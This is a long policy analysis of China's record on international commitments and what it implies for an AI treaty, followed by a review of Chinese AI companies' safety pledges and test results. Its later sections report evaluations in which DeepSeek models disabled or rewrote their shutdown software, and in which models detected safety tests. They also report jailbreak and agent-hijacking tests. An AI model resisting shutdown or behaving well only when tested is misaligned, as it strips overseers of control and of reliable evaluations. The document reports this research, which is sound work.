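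China fell short of its Phase One trade deal commitments in public, so the deal is weak evidence that China cheats in secret. It is better evidence that Beijing will agree to a target it has little prospect of reaching when signing brings immediate relief, in this case an end to rising tariffs. The American negotiators, who wanted a large number to announce, should also have seen that China was unlikely to reach it.

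### Rulings and unwritten rules at the WTO

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. A member that thinks another has broken the rules can bring a complaint to a panel, and if the loser does not change its policy, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate. In 2018, James Bacchus, a former WTO appeals judge, and two colleagues at the Cato Institute, which favours free trade, reviewed the complaints against China. In all but one of the completed cases, China had taken some step towards opening its market.

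China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and the United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2012. They won in 2014, and China scrapped its quotas and export taxes the following year. It has since limited exports in another way, by requiring licences on national security grounds, which WTO rules treat more leniently.

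A dispute over bank cards turned out worse. In 2012 a panel found that China had unfairly protected its own card network, UnionPay. China removed the offending rules and announced that it had complied, but American companies gained almost nothing from the ruling for eight years. China did not let American Express process payments in yuan until 2020, or approve Mastercard until 2023. By then Chinese shoppers mostly paid with their phones.

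The larger American complaint is about unwritten rules. When China joined the World Trade Organization, it promised not to make foreign investors hand over technology in return for permission to operate. The US Trade Representative says officials still demand it, either in private meetings or by leaving applications unanswered until companies agree. China replies that companies share technology voluntarily, through ordinary contracts, and since 2020 Chinese law has forbidden officials to force them.

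The American account is plausible but almost impossible to prove before a panel, because the evidence is a conversation and the company that could testify about it still needs the official's approval. China has also been slow to meet the WTO's requirement that members report their subsidies. It submitted its first report on local government subsidies in 2016, almost 15 years after joining.

A government could treat an AI treaty the same way. It could publish a regulation that caps training runs exactly as the treaty required, then tell a favoured laboratory by phone that nobody would enforce it.

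### The banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, so a treaty called the Montreal Protocol required developing countries, including China, to stop producing it by 2010. China reported that it had done so, and a fund paid by rich countries helped Chinese factories switch to other chemicals.

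Scientists can check such reports from a great distance, because the gas lasts for decades and spreads around the world. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys CFC-11 at a fairly well-known rate, so they can estimate emissions with simple accounting:

emissions in a year = amount destroyed that year + change in the total amount in the air

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012, a sign that emissions had risen. Their basic model put the increase at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Changes in air circulation could have exaggerated the increase by as much as half, but could not explain all of it. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50 percent, which pointed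 to a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to arrive together with industrial pollutants from eastern Asia.

Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again without reporting it, but they could not name a country. Within two months, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, named China. Its investigators contacted Chinese foam companies, tested chemical samples and accused 18 firms of using the gas. As Shiming Yang recounts in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (2024), the investigators explained that China was phasing out the usual substitute while tighter building standards raised demand for insulation, and that the banned gas was a cheap alternative for small manufacturers.

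In May 2019, a second paper in *Nature* traced much of the increase to China. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma take frequent air samples. The researchers used wind records to work out where each plume of polluted air had come from. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Two more papers followed in 2021, and NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the American agency that runs much of the monitoring, brings the figures together:

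| Period | World emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China's emissions fell by about two-thirds in roughly two years, to below their old level. That accounts for about 60 percent of the worldwide drop, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Nobody has located the rest, because few monitoring stations cover the other places it might have come from.

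China's statements were much less impressive than its actions. At a treaty meeting in July 2018, its delegate denounced the Environmental Investigation Agency's report as "baseless accusations" and said that a Chinese investigation had not confirmed it. The next month, according to the agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, the Chinese embassy in London wrote to the *Guardian* that inspectors had found CFC-11 at one of the accused firms, were still investigating six, and had uncovered two illegal producers. By November, China was admitting that its system for monitoring such gases was "extremely weak".

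China then went back to denying the problem. In the second half of 2018, officials had inspected 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 at ten and destroyed two production sites, where they seized 29.9 tonnes. But when the 2019 paper appeared, a centre under the environment ministry said that significant use of the gas in China was "impossible", as Hou (2019) reported in *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*. The centre relied on calculations by the foam industry's own association.

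The 29.9 tonnes seized equals about a day and a half of the extra emissions, which ran at 7,000 tonnes a year. NOAA estimates that foam and other products in eastern China held 75,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013, so the inspectors either missed most of the production or came after it had stopped.

Regulators should not have been completely surprised, either. Shiming Yang writes that regulators had not expected anyone to return to CFC-11 and lacked the equipment to test for it. Yet the ministry's own figures, which Hou quotes, include 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, with 84 tonnes seized. Officials had caught people making or using the gas but apparently did not try to find out how many others were doing so.

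Still, China dealt with the problem. It ran another national inspection in the summer of 2019 with portable detectors, offered rewards to whistleblowers, set standards for testing industrial chemicals and, in 2024, raised the penalties substantially. These measures may not explain all of the fall in emissions. Emissions of two related gases suggest that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018, so part of the fall could have started before the problem became public.

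China was never formally punished for the illegal production. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* reported that the treaty's members had asked for a review that could lead to financial penalties or more help with compliance costs. Japan hinted that it might struggle to keep its payments into the fund at the same level. These warnings and the embarrassment were apparently enough to make China act. But since 2022 scientists have found unexpected emissions of another controlled gas, HFC-23, and suspicion has again fallen on China, its largest potential source.

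### The Spratly Islands and Hong Kong

Critics who say Beijing can't keep a promise often start with the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where China was building artificial islands in 2015. At the news conference where he made the cyber pledge, Xi said of this work that "China does not intend to pursue militarization". By the end of 2016, satellite images showed anti-aircraft guns there, and American officials said in 2018 that China had installed missiles on three of the islands.

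China answers that the islands are its own territory, that any country may defend its territory, and that American warships sailing past are the real militarisation. It also has a defence based on wording, because Xi's sentence describes an intention, does not define "militarization" and was not part of any agreed text. But Obama had just complained about the militarisation of disputed areas, and Xi must have known how Americans would understand the reply.

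Hong Kong is a more serious case because China made the promise in a treaty. In the Joint Declaration of 1984, it promised that Hong Kong would keep a high degree of autonomy, its freedoms and its way of life for 50 years after Britain handed over the city in 1997. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law, under which the authorities have jailed opposition politicians and a newspaper publisher. In 2021 it rewrote the election rules so that only approved "patriots" could stand. Britain then declared China in continuing breach of the treaty.

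Beijing argues that the passages on Hong Kong's freedoms in the Sino-British Joint Declaration set out China's own policy rather than promises to Britain, and that Britain lost any right to supervise the city when it left. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman said the declaration was a historical document with no practical significance. Beijing's position is hard to reconcile with the text, in which the two governments "agree to implement" those same passages. This is probably the clearest example in China's record of Beijing openly discarding a binding promise, and it did so when the promise conflicted with the Party's political control.

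### Why some promises held better

| Promise | Precision | Outside detection | Cost to Beijing of complying | Threat of penalty | Who fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber pledge | Clear ban that depends on intent | Partial, by security firms and spies | High | Sanctions, credible in 2015 | State agencies and contractors |
| Phase One | Exact sums | Complete, from trade figures | High | Weak, since most tariffs were already in force | State and private buyers |
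| WTO rules | Detailed, but only as far as officials write things down | Good for laws, poor for private pressure | Varies | Approved retaliation | Officials at many levels |
| CFC-11 ban | Zero production | Good, but years late | Low | Possible loss of funding | Small private firms |
| Spratly statement | One undefined word | Complete, by satellite | High | None stated | The state |
| Hong Kong | Binding but general | Complete | High for the Party | None in the treaty | The state |

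Detection did little by itself in these cases, whatever it did for arms control. The missing purchases, the missiles and the arrests in Hong Kong were all publicly visible. China complied better on CFC-11 because it lost almost nothing by closing a few illegal workshops and had its reputation and a source of funding to protect. The hacking declined while the penalty was credible and China could still avoid it.

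Precise terms also did less to secure compliance than one might expect. The Phase One trade deal had the most exact targets and the worst result, because the targets bore no relation to what China was likely to buy. They did at least make it clear whether China had complied, whereas people can still dispute whether China has "militarised" the Spratlys.

### Which case is most like an AI agreement?

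The cyber pledge is the closest parallel to a limit on training frontier models, because the Chinese state itself stood to gain from breaking it, could do so in secret and could use contractors to deny responsibility. The pledge's history suggests that Beijing might keep a limit for a year or two under threat of sanctions, then give the forbidden work to a more discreet agency.

The cyber pledge is in some respects too pessimistic a guide to how China would treat an AI agreement. A few people with laptops can steal a design, but they cannot carry out a large training run. Whether a country had broken a cap on compute would not depend on its intentions, so a cap would fit the approach of *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers on turning goals for AI into concrete claims that each side can check. The cyber pledge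 also gave China only relief from sanctions, whereas an AI treaty would hold back American laboratories too, a benefit China could lose by cheating. On the other hand, hackers leave traces on computers in their victims' own country, while a secret training run would leave its traces in China.

The CFC-11 case is a better model for cheating by companies without Beijing's knowledge. Small firms hid the gas in ordinary foam chemicals, much as a laboratory might hide distillation among millions of routine questions to a rival's model. Frontier developers are far fewer and larger than foam makers, so they should be easier to monitor. But Beijing had no strategic use for illegal foam, and it might be much slower to shut down one of its best AI laboratories. Delay would also matter more, because the ozone layer could survive the roughly five years that emissions rose before anyone published the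 evidence, while a secret lead of even one year in AI might make the treaty worthless.

Of these agreements, the Phase One trade deal is the least like an AI limit. It required China to buy American goods, which depended on demand, prices and open borders. An AI cap would only require a country not to exceed it, and a pandemic would not make that harder.

Hong Kong is a relevant precedent if foreign inspection ever seems to threaten Party rule. The data centres that train models may also serve the police and the censors, and a future leader could decide that what happens inside them is no other country's business. Britain had no good response when Beijing decided that about Hong Kong, whereas the United States could at least start training models again.

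## Have Chinese AI companies kept their safety promises?

Several of China's leading AI developers have made voluntary promises about managing the dangers of their models. No inspector checks whether they keep these promises, and no law punishes a company for breaking one. Their record therefore shows how they behave when mainly their reputation is at stake.

### What the companies signed

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Z.ai was the only Chinese company among them (Singer, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, 2025). MiniMax and a smaller start-up, 01.AI, joined later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to explain how they would test whether a model had crossed them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they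 could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company was to publish a framework setting this out before the Paris summit in February 2025.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments from the AI Industry Alliance. They included DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. According to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, signatories should set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research.

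Singer found that some of the Chinese text's wording matched the Seoul text exactly, including a promise to red-team models, which means having testers try to make them do harm. But the Chinese text left out the thresholds and the duty to stop. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive. A company that signed only the Chinese text never promised to publish a framework or to hold back a dangerous model.

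In July 2025 CnAISDA, the Chinese network of safety institutions, repeated the commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. On another account, however, the July text was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and DeepSeek and other large companies had just described how they were carrying out the 2024 promises. Either way, DeepSeek did not withdraw from its original commitment.

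Later pledges cover AI agents. Thirteen Chinese companies signed safety commitments on agents in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. In July, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine and 27 other companies signed a pact on how agents handle personal data, as TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reported. A company could honour this privacy pact in full while selling an agent that resists being shut down.

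### What they have published

Outsiders can look for a published risk framework, published results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and signs that independent testers have examined a model. A company may also run tests it doesn't publish, so a blank in this table does not prove that it did nothing.

| Company | Risk framework | Safety results it has published | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
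| Z.ai | None by June 2026, though due in February 2025 | None on hacking, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2 | Chinese state academy; US government |
| DeepSeek | Policy summary, December 2026 | An evaluation in *Nature* in 2025 | Chinese state academy; two Beijing safety groups |
| Alibaba | None by June 2026 | Some on misaligned behaviour | Chinese state academy |
| Moonshot | None known | Effect of removing cyberattack material | British and US governments |
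| MiniMax | None by October 2025 | Account of M4's hacking abilities | A Beijing safety group |

Z.ai has the clearest broken promise. It signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and the framework it promised was 16 months late when the latest industry survey closed. AI Frontiers wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories, including MiniMax and 01.AI, had fulfilled the commitments. However, the headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model in September and a new safety department at ByteDance in October.

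DeepSeek published nothing like a framework until 3 December 2026, two years after its first pledge. Its new policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). In each area, DeepSeek will compare an unreleased model with its rivals and place it in one of three tiers:

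- An L1 model is weaker than the best open-weight model available. DeepSeek can publish its weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
- An L2 model matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. It needs further risk analysis, protective measures and the approval of an ethics committee.
- An L3 model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish its weights only if the remaining risk is safely below its red lines.

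DeepSeek will also test models without the filters it runs on its own servers, since people who download the weights do not get those filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a Concordia test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without filters and 12 percent with them.

A weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what rivals have released. If a rival published an open-weight model that could help design a virus, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would count as L1. This is partly reasonable, because a second model adds less danger once anyone can download a better one. But if every company used the same rule, one careless release would weaken the standard for all of them.

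DeepSeek also relies on expert judgment rather than numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analyses. The ethics committee will draw its members from DeepSeek's own teams, including product and operations, with outside experts only when the company wants them. But the policy separates the staff who evaluate models from those who release them, and it requires a statement with each new model explaining what risks DeepSeek assessed and why it released the model. DeepSeek's next big release will give outsiders their first chance to see whether it follows the policy.

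Most releases come with no safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine large Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reported that the firm could match published results to 31 of them, and that only nine had results available by launch day. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

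That count probably makes the companies look worse than they are. It starts in 2021, long before any of them had made any promises. It also gives every release equal weight, although a small translation model hardly needs a test for bioweapons knowledge. A fair comparison with American developers would require the same count for them. Still, nine in 857 is so low that many important models must have launched without published results.

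MiniMax has recently been more open. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company found its new M4 model could break some modern encryption schemes and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and will offer them only to approved Chinese research institutions. The article appeared in the state-run *Global Times*, which presented the episode as evidence of Chinese responsibility, but MiniMax has little reason to invent a successful attack on itself.

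### How the Future of Life Institute graded them

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, an American non-profit, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their scores on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

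| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
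| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The main gap in these scores is between the three American leaders and everyone else. The three Chinese companies average 0.74, while Meta, xAI and France's Mistral average 0.77. Z.ai and Alibaba scored better than Meta on current harms, a category that includes privacy and results on standard safety tests. But the reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' ratings mostly to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative.

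The index is slanted towards the views of the institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement it organised. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that tested carefully in private would still score badly. The index leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax and Tencent, and DeepSeek's new policy came too late to be counted.

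### What Chinese testers have found

CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. It judged the risk controllable in one model, low in three, medium in nine and high in two, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT has also found most coding models lack adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

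CAICT's position is awkward because it announced the December 2024 commitments, its parent ministry promotes the industry, and companies choose whether to enter its tests. It also keeps most results anonymous. It found that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful answers rose by 200 percent when testers tried to trick it, but did not say which model. Customers can't avoid the model, and its maker has less reason to fix it. But CAICT has no obvious motive to exaggerate the faults of Chinese models, which makes its unfavorable results more believable.

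In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new subjects. Its first results of 2026 were for agents that run on people's own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse harmful tasks, according to AI Safety in China.

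Smaller Chinese groups name the models they test. Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) adds that the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several other tests, and that DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money or special access.

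Concordia AI publishes an annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*, most recently in July 2026. It also runs a platform that monitors models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. The platform's risk index weighs a model's dangerous abilities against its safeguards. The first results, in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, showed that the highest index of any model had risen over the previous year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. The indexes for GPT and Claude models stayed low, while those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then improved on some measures.

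Concordia's later updates are mixed. In May 2026 it reported better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control. In August it said its indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, though it had launched a new version of the platform in July, so different tests may explain part of the increase. Concordia works closely with Chinese institutions and helped write the framework it wants companies to adopt, but its findings are still unflattering to Chinese developers.

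Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which is a problem for all these testers. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported this of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Fangcun gave the same warning about its own results. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass them all, whatever its developer intended.

### What the US government has found

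The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models for the Commerce Department. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the model's safeguards as mixed:

- It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when testers used well-known tricks to get round its refusals.
- It never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw, where the request did not sound malicious.
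- It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models.
- None of 31 publicly known attacks managed to hijack it when it worked as an agent.

Z.ai published its model's results for coding but none for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. This is probably the best example of a company falling short of its promise to be transparent, because CAISI judged the model to be the strongest open-weight model then available, and Z.ai released it without test results that would help others judge how dangerous it was.

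CAISI's comparison was slightly uneven. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any filters that Z.ai might use online, while the American models in the safeguards tests had their filters on. This setup is realistic because anyone can run GLM-5.2 the same way, but the results reflect Z.ai's decision to publish the weights more than its care in training. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls against China and so has an interest in the results. But CAISI praised the model's resistance to hijacking, which it would be unlikely to do if it were looking for propaganda.

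In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model was already online, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights later that month. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws, while the leading American models scored 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated network attack, but TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* cautions that this does not show how reliably the model could attack real companies.

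These scores measure ability, so they cannot show whether Moonshot kept a promise. They do suggest that weak safeguards in Chinese models have so far mattered less than they would in the strongest American ones, though this difference is shrinking as the gap in ability closes.

### Two better examples

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a risk framework in July 2025 that resembles what the Seoul signatories had promised. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, self-replication and deception. Developers may put a model into normal use if it stays below the yellow line. If it falls between the lines, they must strengthen its protections and control its release. If it crosses a red line, they must suspend development, release or both. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign frontier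 models and reported that none had crossed a red line.

The laboratory set the red lines and did the measurements itself, and as a state-backed institute it loses less than a company would by delaying a product. No company has to follow its framework, but DeepSeek's new policy refers to the red-line categories in the framework's second version. The framework has therefore begun to influence a developer whose models millions of people use.

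Moonshot gave up some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cyberattack material from its training data before the model's release in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement over that model.

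Removing the material is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. People who download the weights can strip out refusals fairly easily, but to restore the missing knowledge they must find it and teach it to the model. Moonshot gave up little by removing the material, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models in early December. Outsiders can check the 81 percent figure because Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but they can't check the 90.5 percent figure, which presumably belongs to a version it never released.

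This is evidence of a commitment to safety, but only weak evidence. A company that cared only about test scores would not have done it, but one that wanted good publicity with little sacrifice might have.

### Western companies have also fallen short

Z.ai was far from the only company to miss the Seoul deadline. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had a frontier safety framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and more than half of those frameworks had appeared that year. Mistral, an original signatory, still had no full framework in June 2026 and ranked below DeepSeek in the Future of Life Institute's index.

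xAI did publish a framework with numerical thresholds. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that it did not say what xAI would do when a model crossed one, and the 2026 edition found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company.

The leading American companies have published much more but have retreated from the most important promise. According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost".

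The retreat is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. A Chinese company could make the same argument, but most Chinese developers never promised to pause. Like their government in arms control, they have refused strict limits more often than they have broken limits they had accepted.

American companies are ahead of Chinese ones on outside testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, examined an early version of a model for signs of deception and self-preservation before its release. The testers could publish their findings, though the developer could review them first and might remove parts. No Chinese developer is known to have given a foreign institute this kind of access. Most outside tests of Chinese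 models use the public service or the downloaded weights, so they often begin after the model's release.

### Why do Chinese companies publish so little?

One possible explanation is that companies sign in bad faith, to please officials or foreign customers, and never intend to test anything. Z.ai's missing framework fits this explanation, but so does Mistral's, and few people conclude from Mistral's that France would cheat on a treaty. If careless companies everywhere fail to publish, a failure to publish is poor evidence about China in particular.

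A shortage of money and chips explains some of it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) lists safety evaluation among the uses competing for China's scarce chips. Testing a model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities means running it many thousands of times, and a small developer may prefer to use that computing time to serve customers. But writing a framework needs no chips. Z.ai earned only $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at about $65 billion by July 2026, so it could surely have afforded a few people to write one, and Alibaba and Tencent could have done so even more easily.

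Different disclosure habits probably explain more. DIGITIMES relayed a *South China Morning Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks without publishing it. Experts told DIGITIMES that Chinese companies stay discreet because the authorities are alert to AI's dangers and bad news could damage market confidence. American companies, by contrast, can use risk reports to attract investors.

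DeepSeek has published unflattering results when doing so brought scientific recognition. Its paper in *Nature* showed that its R1 model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were particularly easy to manipulate into giving harmful answers, according to Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models*. This suggests that DeepSeek does not try to hide every fault, but one paper in a scientific journal does not show that it reports them regularly.

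Chinese companies may also tell officials things they do not tell the public. According to ChinAI, the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan has described frontier AI regulation in China as depending mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". Foreign governments cannot yet tell whether companies already test their models and report the results privately. If they do, an agreement could ask them to share those results more widely, but otherwise it would first have to make them start testing.

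## Do Chinese AI companies answer to the state, and can it bind them?

People who doubt a deal with China often hold two conflicting worries about its AI companies. One is that a laboratory cannot refuse an order from the Party, so Beijing could have it carry out a forbidden training run in secret, and the laboratory's own promises would offer little assurance. The other is that Beijing cannot make laboratories obey, so they could break a treaty it had signed in good faith.

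Tighter state control makes it easier for Beijing to order companies to break AI commitments, and harder for companies to break them without its knowledge. Both can still happen, because a government may be able to force any one company to do almost anything but lack the staff to watch all of them.

### What the National Intelligence Law says

American officials who say that Chinese companies cannot refuse the state usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for this help. Under Article 28, the authorities can impose up to 15 days' detention on people who obstruct the agencies, or prosecute them in serious cases. Article 8 requires the agencies to act lawfully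 and respect people's rights, but provides no way to enforce this.

Scholars disagree about how much the National Intelligence Law changed. Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist on Chinese security policy, wrote in *Lawfare* in 2017 that the law moved from defence to offence, since earlier laws had mainly been about citizens helping to catch foreign spies. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School argues in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024) that foreigners have read too much into Article 7.

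The telecoms company Huawei tried to use the wording in its defence. In 2018 it gave American regulators an opinion in which the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun said that Chinese law did not let the government make Huawei plant spying tools in its equipment. Donald Clarke of George Washington University replied that this missed the point, because no independent court in China would protect a company that refused. Clarke seems right, and his argument makes the dispute over Article 7 much less important, because the Party could make demands of a company before the law was passed in 2017 and could still do so if it repealed the law.

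For an AI treaty, the duty of secrecy may matter more than the duty to help. If the security services ordered a laboratory to exceed the treaty's cap, an employee who told foreign inspectors would be committing a crime. American companies can also receive secret surveillance orders, but they can challenge them in court, as Yahoo did unsuccessfully in 2007. No Chinese company is known to have challenged a comparable order in court.

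### Party committees, state money and the army

Party rules require any organisation with at least three Party members to set up a Party cell, so all the large AI companies presumably have one. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, its formal job is mainly to promote Party policy and encourage the company to obey the law. A committee secretary who is also a middle manager may have little say over what the company builds, but still gives officials a contact inside the company.

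The state also gains influence by buying small stakes in companies. In 2021 a state-backed firm acquired 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and one of its three board seats. Investors call such holdings "golden shares" because they carry far more power than stakes of that size normally would.

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the fullest recent case that Chinese AI developers are instruments of the state (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their joint report is mainly a warning to American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. Its three examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used the models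 for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

The chairmen write that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". They say state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power sustain the leading developers despite heavy losses. They also cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". One annex covers Z.ai and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, and another is classified.

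The subsidies are good evidence that Beijing has leverage, but not that it gave particular orders. A company that loses money every month can't easily offend the people who cover its losses. Publishing weights also suits a company that wants foreign customers but has too few chips to serve them all, so the developers might have done much the same without the State Council. Beijing could use the same leverage just as well to enforce a treaty, by cutting off money and chips to a laboratory that broke a cap.

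Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of using civilian technology, factories and talent to serve the military. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. American officials have often described it as a system in which every company must hand its technology to the military. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), thought this was an overstatement. They saw the policy as largely an effort to break down barriers between the military and private business, with mixed success.

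The barriers have since come down somewhat. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a Georgetown University study, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State defence companies and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, roughly three quarters were businesses that reported no state ownership.

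Selling AI to an army doesn't prove bad faith, since American companies do it too. The Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. When the US Department of War added more companies to its list of "Chinese military companies" in June 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security (*MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Department of War’s Inclusion*). But military work makes a treaty harder to verify, because a laboratory that serves the PLA will have rooms that Beijing doesn't want foreigners to enter, even if no one is training a forbidden model in them.

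Some warnings about Chinese AI do not assume that the state gives companies orders. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that wide use of Chinese models gives the Party leverage and spreads its ideology "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". That may be a good reason for a bank to avoid a Chinese model, but it has little bearing on whether a Chinese laboratory would comply with a cap on training.

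### Where the state's control is weak

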